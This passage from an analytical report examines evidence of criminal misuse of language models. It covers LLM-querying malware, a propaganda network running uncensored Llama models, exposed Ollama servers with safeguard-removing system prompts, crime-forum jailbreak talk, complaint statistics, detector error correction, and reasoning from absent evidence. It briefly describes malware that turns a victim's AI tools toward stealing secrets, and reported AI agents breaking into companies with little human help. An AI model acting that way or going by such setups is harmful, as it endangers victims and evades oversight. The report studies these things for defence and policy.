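| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | Hugging Face, probably with stolen keys | Live attacks on Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini, hosted | Google's API | Probably a test |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini, hosted | Google's API, with a key in the code | Experimental |
| QUIETVAULT | Whatever the victim has installed | The victim's own AI tools | Live attacks |
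| MalTerminal | GPT-4, hosted | OpenAI's API | None found |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss:20b, open-weight | An interface compatible with Ollama | Proof of concept |

The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised security testing. PromptLock is the only one of these six designed around software for self-hosting. It uses Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. The details of PromptLock's model come from the security firm SonicWall.

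Researchers can search for such programs by looking for API keys, many of which have a format specific to one provider. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search of a year's files on VirusTotal that found over 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of the samples were harmless programs whose developers had accidentally exposed a key. So SentinelOne's researchers also searched for text that looked like prompts and used a model to judge whether its purpose was malicious, which led them to MalTerminal.

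Keys are also a weakness for the attacker, because a provider that finds one can revoke it and stop the program from getting answers. Some attackers already have ways around revocation. The operators of PROMPTSPY, an Android program that has Gemini work out where to tap on a victim's phone, can send it new keys remotely. QUIETVAULT doesn't need a key from the attacker, because it uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other secrets.

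A search for providers' keys is also biased towards hosted models. A program that contacts a model on the attacker's own server doesn't need a key from OpenAI or Google, so this search would miss it. Researchers might still find the prompts or the server's address, unless the attacker disguised them.

### Inferring AI use from code

Most malware doesn't query a model, so investigators who want to know whether AI helped create it have to study the code. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a program that exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The program let someone with a valid password get past the second login check. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack, but Google warned the tool's developers and may have prevented the attack.

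Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI to help find the flaw and exploit it. It based this judgement on several signs:

- The code contained many explanatory notes of the sort found in a tutorial.
- One note gave the flaw a severity score that appeared to be invented.
- The layout, help menus and coloured text resembled the textbook examples that models learn from.
- The flaw was a mistake in the tool's logic, where a developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login rules. Automated testing tools look mainly for crashes and unsafe input, whereas language models are comparatively good at noticing this kind of contradiction.

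The first three signs are good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the program. A criminal has little reason to explain an attack to the reader, and even less to make up a severity score. A person could have started from someone else's AI-written template, but AI would still have contributed to the code.

The evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker. People also find mistakes in logic, so a skilled hacker could have discovered this one and then asked a model to write the program. Google's conclusion covers both steps, but most of the signs relate only to writing the program. "High confidence" is an analyst's judgement, not a measured error rate. To measure that rate, somebody would have to test the same analysts on programs whose origins were known, including code by people who write long notes.

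The signs don't show which model was used either. Google said it didn't believe Gemini was involved, so the criminals may have used another company's hosted model or one they ran themselves. If they used a local model, there may be no record that could confirm the judgement.

Another case left less doubt that hackers had used a model. Hackers linked to Russia attacked Ukrainian organisations with malware called CANFAIL, which contained large blocks of useless code to disguise its purpose. Comments in the code labelled these blocks as unused. Someone trying to fool an analyst wouldn't normally do that, so the hackers had probably asked a model to write the useless code and failed to remove the comments it added.

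A more careful attacker would delete the comments. Investigators can therefore be fairly confident that AI was used when they find several strong signs of it, but they learn very little from finding none. The method will also become less informative as more programmers use AI, because malware often includes code borrowed from legitimate projects.

Even finding the attackers' software may not show where the model ran. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that hackers are using frameworks that coordinate several AI agents during an intrusion. An attacker can run such a framework on a private server while using a hosted model.

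### A propaganda network with its own models

The best-documented malicious use of a self-hosted language model is by a Russian propaganda network called CopyCop, or Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 websites created that year to the network. Most posed as local news outlets in countries including the United States, France and Germany. The security firm believes that John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

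CopyCop uses AI to rewrite large numbers of real news articles with a pro-Russian slant, which makes the sites look active. It then uses some of them to publish invented scandals about politicians. Recorded Future concluded that the network very likely runs uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. The evidence came from several places:

- An article published in February 2025 still contained a model's reply to the operator, including a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023.
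- In March 2025, a website linked to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a program that people often use to chat with self-hosted models.
- Dougan complained at a Moscow event in January 2025 that Western models were biased, and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama.
- He later told French television that he used his own models. The footage showed a script with a command to restart Ollama.

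*The Washington Post* and the US Treasury had separately reported that the GRU paid for Dougan's AI servers. Together, this is strong evidence of self-hosting. The exact model is less certain. Recorded Future suggested two candidates partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions, and models often give the wrong date when asked for their knowledge cutoff.

None of this evidence came from Meta, whose model the network had apparently adapted. Investigators benefited from an operator who gave interviews and published his model's mistakes. Recorded Future thought those mistakes came partly from using uncensored models, because removing safeguards can make a model worse at following instructions. A network with a better model and a less talkative operator could be doing the same thing unnoticed.

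CopyCop's influence probably didn't come from the model's output. Its stories regularly reached level 3 or 4 on the Breakout Scale, but sympathetic influencers spread them, and the most successful tended to be fabricated videos and documents rather than the rewritten news.

### Servers left open to the internet

SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for self-hosted models directly. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, normally accepts requests only from that computer, but the user can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared in only one observation, while 13% accounted for about three quarters of all observations.

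At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, but the researchers could read only some of the instructions. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could see the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed. The possible uses included hacking, fraud, harassment and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

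These figures describe what the owners had set the models up to do, and "could enable" is a much lower standard than evidence of a crime. The researchers couldn't tell from a system prompt whether anyone had used the model to hurt somebody. An owner might also be a victim, since strangers can use an open server. A spammer could, for example, run requests on a hobbyist's computer and leave them with the electricity bill. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes the known cases of such misuse as anecdotal.

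We also can't apply the 2% figure to self-hosted models in general. The survey covers only people who opened their servers, deliberately or by mistake, so it misses criminals and companies that secured theirs. Nobody knows whether the people it covers are more or less likely than other users to be malicious. The survey does show that people run open-weight models on a large scale, and that even researchers scanning the whole internet can usually see the models but not the conversations.

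### Leaked data and seized computers

A leak can expose conversations that no scan would reach. Muah.AI is an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users on its Discord server. Lin and colleagues cite the news site 404 Media, which reported in 2024 that data hacked from the service included prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI had rules against such prompts and began removing them, but some users got around the rules.

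The service had disguised its models with names such as "LLMv1 (NSFW)". The researchers identified them from users' discussions as two uncensored models from the Dolphin family. One was a version of dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b, which is also one of Recorded Future's two candidates for the model behind CopyCop. A developer or website counting downloads couldn't have distinguished these two uses from each other or from harmless ones.

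The Muah.AI leak is strong evidence that some people sought sexual content about children from a service running uncensored models. Together, the leak and the server survey show that the risk is real. But neither shows how many people use self-hosted models to make such material, or whether police identified any of those involved.

Police who seize a computer may recover the model, the prompts and everything it produced, which would be better evidence than a provider's records of one account. But they need a reason to seize it first, and the use of a local model won't normally give them one. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator. They reflect what people did months or years earlier, and include only cases that led to a charge. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism has recorded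 more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, but that count would not include anyone who used a private model and was never caught.

### How much is missing?

Public evidence almost certainly underrepresents the misuse of self-hosted models, because it leaves no provider records, the richest source of cases. How much it does so depends on how much more likely hosted misuse is to become public. Suppose 5 out of 100 documented cases involved self-hosted models. If a hosted case was 20 times as likely to become public, self-hosted models would account for about half of all misuse. If it was only five times as likely, they would account for about a fifth. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the small number of documented self-hosted cases is compatible with very different totals of self-hosted misuse.

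But criminals also have good reasons to prefer hosted models, because the best ones are more capable and don't require expensive hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it far too large for a home computer. The models on the servers that SentinelOne surveyed were much smaller, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

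Attackers' behaviour also suggests that they prefer hosted models. In May 2026, Google described groups using automated registration and specialised software to get anonymous access to premium hosted models, which they would have little reason to do if a free local model worked equally well. Even Muah.AI sells access to GPT-4 in its more expensive subscriptions. Most of the working crime services in the 2024 study also ran on OpenAI's models. The researchers found those services through advertisements, so providers' better records can't explain why hosted models predominated, although the sample is small and dates from 2023.

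Some people misuse hosted models despite their safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and produce fake sexual images of children.

The hidden share of misuse is therefore probably largest where a modest model is good enough and the user particularly values privacy or a lack of restrictions, as with propaganda, bulk scam messages and sexual abuse material. The hidden share is probably smaller for complex break-ins, where a more capable model can determine whether the attack succeeds. That advantage may not last, since the best open-weight models are not far behind. Groups that can afford the hardware may soon be able to run the kinds of automated attack that providers reported in 2026, and no provider would be able to see them.

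## What do crime forums, victims' complaints and the messages themselves show?

AI providers draw their evidence of misuse from their own records and choose what to release. Forum posts, complaints to the police and scam messages exist regardless of what providers disclose. These sources can also reveal people who never had an account with a provider, including those who run a model on their own machine.

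### What people on crime forums talk about

Hughes and colleagues based their finding that criminals mostly adopt mainstream AI tools on CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels. The posts span more than 15 years. The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests) and kept matching threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers closely read about 3,200 of the resulting 97,895 threads.

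They drew 600 of those threads at random and used a small language model to select the rest of the sample for relevance to AI coding. The threads the model selected were longer and more detailed, but would have been "wholly misleading" on their own, because they were mostly the discussions of coding that its instructions described. The random threads showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

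Most of those uses were in schemes that earn very little per attempt. People filled websites with generated articles to collect advertising money, ran social media bots, sold e-books written by ChatGPT, and chatted with the targets of romance scams. They had automated much of this work before language models existed, and they still had to do a lot by hand to avoid detection by search engines and social networks. Some also used other kinds of AI. One forum user described answering customers in a cloned voice and making video calls with a faked face when someone demanded proof.

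Models helped with programming, but mainly for people who could already program, and who often used them in their lawful jobs. Beginners couldn't tell which part of the code had gone wrong or what to ask for next. They also needed a model less because ready-made attack scripts, many of them free, already circulate on the forums. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw.

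The forums also show people giving up. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for the mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Many turned to older open-weight models, which they found slower and less useful. Providers can count the requests they block, but they can't easily see how much effort users wasted or where those users went next. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards slow down large-scale misuse even though determined people get round them. They suggested tracking what sellers charge for forbidden images as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. In 2023, one seller asked $1 for each fake nude.

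### The market that wasn't there

Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion on these forums of using AI agents for the dull work of running a criminal business, such as setting up servers, looking after networks of infected computers and turning stolen money into cash. They also found no market for such services, which they would have expected to see by the end of 2025. Agents could in principle do some of this work, and once a method works, somebody on the forums usually starts selling a tool or a tutorial.

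This absence is stronger evidence than most, because sellers have to advertise. But the researchers' own material suggests that people could be using agents without creating a market for them, since a criminal who can subscribe to a general-purpose agent doesn't need a specialist seller. When forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others usually told them to use the mainstream companies' agents.

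People may also talk less about a method because it works. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of fairly successful adoption, since people had less to ask once they had learned how to do it. Discussion of criminal logistics had no such early peak, so low use more likely explains why people say little about it, at least among those who use these forums.

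The finding was also out of date fairly quickly. In August 2026 Hughes and colleagues added data up to 10 July, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 threads. They found that forum users had adopted Claude for coding on a large scale since January, much as lawful programmers had. Some were now discussing agents, mostly for routine maintenance and running bots. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful, and people who had finished an AI-assisted project often complained that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers still saw no evidence that AI had greatly changed the hacking side of cybercrime.

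The researchers' data come from forums that anyone can join, so they don't cover invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations or people who only talk privately. The researchers also deliberately excluded state-backed groups, and some of the communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. The study is therefore strong evidence about ordinary users of open crime forums, but very weak evidence about anyone who could run an espionage campaign.

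### Little use or little talk?

Dread is a Reddit-like discussion site on Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine Dread communities, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, then counted the messages that matched any of 32 AI-related expressions.

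| Stage | What people discuss | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
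| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The clearest pattern is that hackers talk about AI much more than fraudsters do. Sundriyal and colleagues concluded that AI "saturates" the communities that build knowledge, meaning the first three stages, and leaves the last three largely untouched. That overstates the contrast, because even in the hacking community about 99 messages in 100 don't mention AI. Without that community, the share that do is 0.14% for the other two knowledge-building stages, barely above the 0.11% for the three later ones.

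The execution and extraction stages do stand out, with only eight mentions in nearly 17,700 messages, compared with about 25 expected at the 0.14% rate. The count could be low because fraudsters rarely use models at these stages, because adoption is only beginning, or because they don't discuss their use of models in semi-public places. Sundriyal and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell which from their data.

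Posts about execution typically get two comments, and many look like offers that lead to a private conversation, so the lack of talk about AI there is weak evidence that people aren't using it. Posts about laundering get more comments than those at any other stage, typically four, and people there discuss their problems at length but still hardly mention AI. That is moderately good evidence that they don't think of it as an important tool for laundering, though someone who had a chatbot draft a letter to a bank might not bother to say so.

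The search could also have missed relevant messages, because the published list of terms includes ChatGPT, Claude and WormGPT but not DeepSeek or the word "AI" by itself. But a message making fun of ChatGPT counted as a mention. The numbers therefore measure how often people name certain products, which may have little to do with how often they use them.

### What victims report

Complaints cover crimes that forum users may never have discussed. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472, less than 4.5% of all reported losses. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) notes that this was the first IC3 report with a section on AI, so there are no earlier IC3 figures on AI to compare with these.

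Each complaint to IC3 has one crime type, such as investment fraud, and may also have descriptors, which record the tools involved. IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply these labels. The "AI Related" descriptor means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The definition doesn't require anyone to examine the scammer's messages or confirm that a model wrote them.

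The label can therefore miss cases that involved AI and include cases that didn't. Someone who loses money to a chatbot posing as a financial adviser may never suspect that it was a chatbot, so the complaint won't mention AI. But a person who invests in a fictitious "AI trading platform" is likely to mention AI even if the scammers used none. The second error could matter a lot, because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses and cases mentioning cryptocurrency for $659 million (the two overlap). The label also covers cloned voices and faked videos, so it includes more than language model misuse.

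| Crime type | All losses in 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | Over $8 billion | $632 million | Under 8% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Personal data breach | $1.31 billion | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2.13 billion | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

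The FBI took the gap between $632 million and $8 billion as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap alone can't establish it, because we would see the same gap if most investment scammers didn't use AI. To tell these possibilities apart, the FBI would need evidence from the scammers' side, such as seized computers.

Its breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The listed types add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, leaving nearly 8,900 AI-related complaints unaccounted for. Only 118 of the listed complaints concern malware, ransomware or breaches of an organisation's data. The most alarming cases providers have described are of this kind, but a company whose files are stolen can't normally tell whether a person or an AI agent took them.

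Losses are also a poor measure of some harms. AI-related extortion accounted for 1,764 complaints but less than $3 million in losses, and another 763 complaints concerned harassment or stalking. Complainants aged 17 or younger filed 355 AI-related complaints, with total losses of only about $126,000. These figures exclude people who never contacted the FBI.

The $893 million is the total of losses reported in complaints that mention AI, so the true cost of AI-enabled crime could be higher or lower. The complaints do show that many people who lost money thought AI was relevant. If the FBI keeps the definition the same, the change from year to year may be more informative than the total.

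### How detectors work and fail

Researchers can examine the messages themselves instead of relying on what victims noticed. They usually have only the text, so they have to infer whether a model wrote it.

One way to detect machine-written text is to train a classifier on examples written by people and by models. OpenAI did this in 2019, and its detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest version of GPT-2, but the company didn't consider it accurate enough to use by itself. Another method measures how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do.

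A third approach, stylometry, counts features of the writing. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) describes a detector that used 60 such features, including the number of commands, the density of clauses and the use of first-person pronouns. It was 96% accurate on phishing emails the researchers had assembled.

Results like these often don't carry over to real messages. A detector learns the patterns of particular models, and newer models write differently. Criminals can also edit the text or tell the model to imitate someone's style. Short messages contain little evidence for a detector to use, and formal or formulaic human writing can be mistaken for a machine's. Designers can reduce false accusations by making the detector require stronger evidence, but it then misses more machine-written text.

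A detector that makes mistakes about individual messages can still give a good estimate for a large collection, provided that researchers know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written messages that it flags. Specificity is the share of human-written messages that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of machine-written messages, the share it flags will be:

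flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part consists of correct flags and the second of false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If it flags 15% of a collection of messages, the true share is (0.15 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.94, or about 14.9%, because missed messages and false alarms nearly cancel out. If it flags 2%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.94, or about 1.1%, and roughly half of the flagged messages are false alarms.

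The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 15% flagged | True share if 2% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 15.3% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 98% | 14.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 99% | 28.6% | 2.0% |

A one-point error in a detector's specificity can make machine-written messages seem absent when they are rare. When they are common, the greater danger is that the detector has become less sensitive to newer models. If it catches only half of their output, it would flag 15% of a collection in which the true share was almost 29%.

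### Machine-written spam and phishing

The best measurement of machine-written email comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a company that sells email security. They studied spam and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they assumed people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release. They treated any of those emails that a detector flagged as false alarms, which let them measure its false-alarm rate on the kind of text they wanted to study. They also tested their detectors on emails they had generated with language models.

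*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that by April 2025, models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The researchers considered these estimates conservative.

Models probably wrote a few of the older emails that the researchers treated as human, because by March 2022 OpenAI had already stopped customers who were using GPT-3 for spam. But this would make the detectors' false alarm rate look too high and the later estimates slightly too low, so it can't explain a rise to 51%. A more serious possibility is that people's own writing has changed since 2022, for example because spammers copy templates that a model originally wrote.

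The collection also contains only emails that Barracuda identified as unwanted or malicious. If models help attackers get past its filters, the study would miss some of the emails that matter most. The 51% figure is for spam, much of which is just unwanted advertising, so the 14% for business email compromise is the better guide to malicious misuse as this report defines it. Those messages can be very short, which may make machine writing harder to detect.

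The emails also show that senders mostly used a model to correct and polish the wording and to produce several versions of the same message, perhaps to find out which worked best. The tricks, such as creating a sense of urgency, stayed the same. But Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Cybersecurity Asia that "we can only see the attack, but don't know how it was generated". A detector can't distinguish a scam written entirely by a chatbot from one the sender drafted and had a chatbot correct.

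A looser definition produces a much larger number. AutoSPF quotes a 2025 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as saying that "AI-supported" campaigns made up more than 80% of observed social engineering (tricking people into giving something away). A campaign could qualify because a model wrote the emails, produced an image or helped choose the targets. ENISA also qualified the figure with "reportedly", so we can't treat it as a measurement comparable to the 51%.

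Current models could do much more than polish messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which fully automated phishing emails aimed at particular people got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts. The researchers estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

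Real attackers seem to make little use of this ability. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines 6,000 emails sampled from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), which collects reports of phishing. The researchers classified 3,937 of them as spear phishing, but only 8.6% of these were personalised. When the researchers gave language models information from people's social media accounts, 75% to 92% of the resulting emails were personalised.

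That is fairly good evidence that mass personalisation hadn't become normal in the emails people reported. Models could still have written some of them, since a model can also produce a generic message, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* notes that some of the APWG emails from 2023 onwards may have involved AI. Reported emails are also a biased sample, because somebody has to recognise an email as phishing before reporting it, and a well-personalised one is harder to recognise.

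In April 2025, when models were writing about half of the spam in the email study, AI had barely come up in Dread's discussions of carrying out fraud and cashing out. This shows that criminals can widely adopt a model for routine writing without the practice being much discussed on a major fraud forum. It doesn't prove that the forum's users were hiding anything, because they and the spammers are mostly different people.

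### Fake social media accounts

There is much less reliable data on how many social media accounts language models run. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots. But simple programs can run such accounts too, and some of the accounts are harmless, so the estimate measures neither language model use nor malicious misuse.

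Bot detectors have the same weakness as email detectors. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a review of the research, describes studies in which detectors were more than 98% accurate on traditional bots. The same studies found that bots using more capable language models were harder to distinguish from people.

Platforms can reduce this problem by relying less on what an account writes and more on how it behaves, since a model that writes convincing posts still can't easily give a new account years of normal activity. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) recommends ensuring that a detector works well on behaviour alone, because detectors based on content will gradually become less reliable.

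The researchers ran their behavioural detector on 100 accounts from an older collection, and it rated 16 of them as more likely than not to be bots. The accounts had no labels, so nobody could check which of the 16 were bots or how many bots the detector had missed among the rest. Without the detector's error rates on these accounts, the correction formula can't turn 16% into an estimate of the true share. For the same reason, many published percentages for fake accounts can't be corrected either.

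### Why the forums look calmer than the threat reports

Hughes and colleagues summed up their advice to industry, policymakers and police as "don't panic". Meanwhile, Anthropic and Google were describing AI agents that broke into companies and stole data with little human help. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in whom each group studied, when, and what it counted.

The providers' most alarming cases involve state-backed groups and skilled extortionists, most of whom have no reason to ask for coding help on an open forum. Scammers appear both on the forums and in the providers' cases, and in both they used ordinary commercial models for romance fraud and bulk messages. Anthropic's study of banned accounts also found that few had used Claude to move through a victim's network.

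The sources also cover different periods. The main forum sample ended in December 2025, just as the period covered by Anthropic's September 2026 report was beginning. Data extended to July 2026 show much wider use of AI for coding, which narrows the gap, but they end too early to capture any response to the attack systems that Google described that autumn.

The two sides also use different thresholds. A single automated break-in is enough for a threat report. Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed how the criminal economy works, and even a hundred such break-ins might not show that if thousands of other criminals carried on as before. A spammer who uses ChatGPT to correct his grammar has changed very little by their standard, but his emails count towards the 51% in the email study.

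Anthropic's investigators think AI now supplies much of the expertise that lone attackers used to lack, whereas the forum researchers found that it gave beginners little help. Both could be describing accurately what they saw, because beginners who succeed have less reason to ask for help on a forum, and those who fail are unlikely to appear in a threat report. Neither source says how many unskilled people tried, which researchers would need to know to work out how often AI turns such people into capable attackers.

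## What does an absence of public evidence prove?

A lack of public reports that a model has been misused may be strong evidence that it hasn't been, or almost no evidence. The strength depends on how likely someone was to notice any misuse and publish it.

If misuse makes a public report even slightly more likely, then the lack of a report makes misuse slightly less likely. The common saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is therefore wrong, taken literally. *The Bayes Who Wasn't There* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, making this point. He adds that the evidence may be strong or very weak, "depending on how likely the cause is to produce the observation". The philosophers Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, defend some inferences from missing evidence and refer readers to Elliott Sober for a probabilistic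 treatment.

### Putting numbers on silence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. To apply it to silence, take the chance that misuse is happening and nobody has reported it, then divide by the total chance that there are no reports, for whatever reason. With M for misuse and S for silence:

P(M | S) = P(S | M) × P(M) / [P(S | M) × P(M) + P(S | not M) × P(not M)]

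P(M) is the probability we assign to misuse before looking for evidence. P(S | M) is the probability of finding no public evidence if misuse is happening, and P(S | not M) is that probability if it isn't.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are misusing a certain model. If they are, she expects 20 groups to be doing it, each with a 2% chance of being detected within a year. If the groups' chances are independent, the probability that all 20 stay hidden is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. She also assumes that nobody publishes false cases, so if there is no misuse, there will certainly be no reported cases. After a year without any reported cases, she should put the probability of misuse at (0.67 × 0.5) / (0.67 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or about 40%.

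If each group had a 20% chance of being detected, the chance of all 20 staying hidden would be only about 1 in 87, and her belief would fall to about 1%.

| What the analyst assumes | Chance of silence if there is misuse | Her belief in misuse after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 groups, 2% detection probability each | 67% | 40% |
| 20 groups, 20% each | 1% | 1% |
| 1 group, 20% | 80% | 44% |
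| 20 groups, 20% each, but an even chance that all the watchers are blind | 51% | 34% |

An absence of public evidence is much stronger evidence against widespread misuse than against a small amount. With the same people watching, it almost rules out 20 groups misusing models, but if the analyst suspected only one group, it leaves a 44% probability that the group is doing so.

In the last row, the watchers may share a blind spot. Perhaps they all watch only hosted models, while the groups run models on their own machines. If there is an even chance of that, the probability of silence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.012, or about 0.51. Better watching would barely lower her belief, since even watchers who caught every group they could see would only bring it down to 33%. To lower it further, she would have to find out whether the blind spot exists.

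Sherlock Holmes took a similar risk in an Arthur Conan Doyle story when he inferred that a dog knew a horse thief because it didn't bark on the night of the theft. The dog would also have stayed quiet for a stranger if it was asleep or drugged. Duncan (2012) points out in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* that Holmes never checked for either, although the thief had drugged the stable boy.

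Two people who accept the 2% figure could still reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. Someone who began at 90% would still be at 86% after the silent year, while someone who began at 20% would drop to 14%.

### What goes into the detection probability

Suppose that somebody notices half of all cases of misuse, recognises a model's involvement in 40% of those, and publishes 10% of the cases recognised. The public would then learn of 2% of all cases. Publishing every recognised case would raise that to 20%. A year without published cases could therefore mean very different things depending on a company's publication policy, even if its monitoring stayed the same.

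Pedersen and Kallestrup build on five conditions that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out for inferring from silence that an event didn't happen. A source must cover the subject, and its coverage must be reliable. It must have had enough time to find and report such an event, and it must have reported nothing. We must also be able to receive any report it makes.

Public evidence of misuse can lag behind what a provider knows. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 that turned out to be the GTG-1002 espionage campaign against about 30 targets, but according to Fortune (2025) it didn't publish the case until mid-November. The lack of a public report in October would therefore have been false reassurance, because Anthropic already knew about the activity.

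Sometimes a provider knows about attempted misuse but doesn't report it to the authorities. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked ChatGPT for instructions on making poisons and biological weapons, but reported none of the incidents to the authorities. The public eventually heard about these requests, but a search of police records would not have found them.

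The last condition can fail even when the information is public. A columnist in Illinois Times describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply, saying he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had received little news coverage. Anyone who relies on newspapers to learn about misuse would likewise miss cases that appear only in a security firm's technical blog.

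Historians have a stricter test for inferring that an event didn't happen because a document leaves it out. Under John Lange's 1966 conditions, which Duncan describes, the document's author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author couldn't have overlooked. Providers' threat reports mostly fail the first condition, since a company that publishes its most notable cases isn't trying to list them all. So if a threat report doesn't mention forged invoices, for example, we learn very little about how many people use models to forge them.

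Duncan cites Christopher Stephens, who argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" fails when people have actively looked for the evidence. Researchers had looked for a market for AI agents on crime forums, so their failure to find one is worth taking seriously.

### "Not one" documented case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known argument from silence about language models through the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2023. Meta had just announced its LLaMA model for researchers, and someone had leaked it within about a week. Many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation.

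Narayanan and Kapoor replied that models only slightly less capable, such as the open-weight GPT-J, had been available for years. People had long predicted a wave of malicious use, yet there didn't seem to be any documented cases: "Not one, except for a research study." They thought it unlikely that malicious use was common but hidden, because so many harmless misuses had come to light. Students had cheated on homework, machine-written submissions had swamped a science fiction magazine and a question-and-answer site, and the news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors. A university had sent condolences written by a chatbot after a shooting.

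They also gave reasons to expect little harm. Citing the philosopher Seth Lazar, they argued that the cost of writing lies doesn't limit influence operations. Scammers likewise have less trouble writing emails than finding the few people who will fall for them. Some make their messages unconvincing so that only the most vulnerable people reply.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who noticed students cheating would probably have noticed criminal misuse too. The public can notice many cheats simply because so many students cheat. Suppose that 100,000 students cheat and one in 1,000 makes the news, which gives 100 stories. If each of the analyst's 20 criminal groups has a 2% chance of making the news, they would produce an average of 0.4 stories, and usually none, even though each group is 20 times as likely to be exposed as each student.

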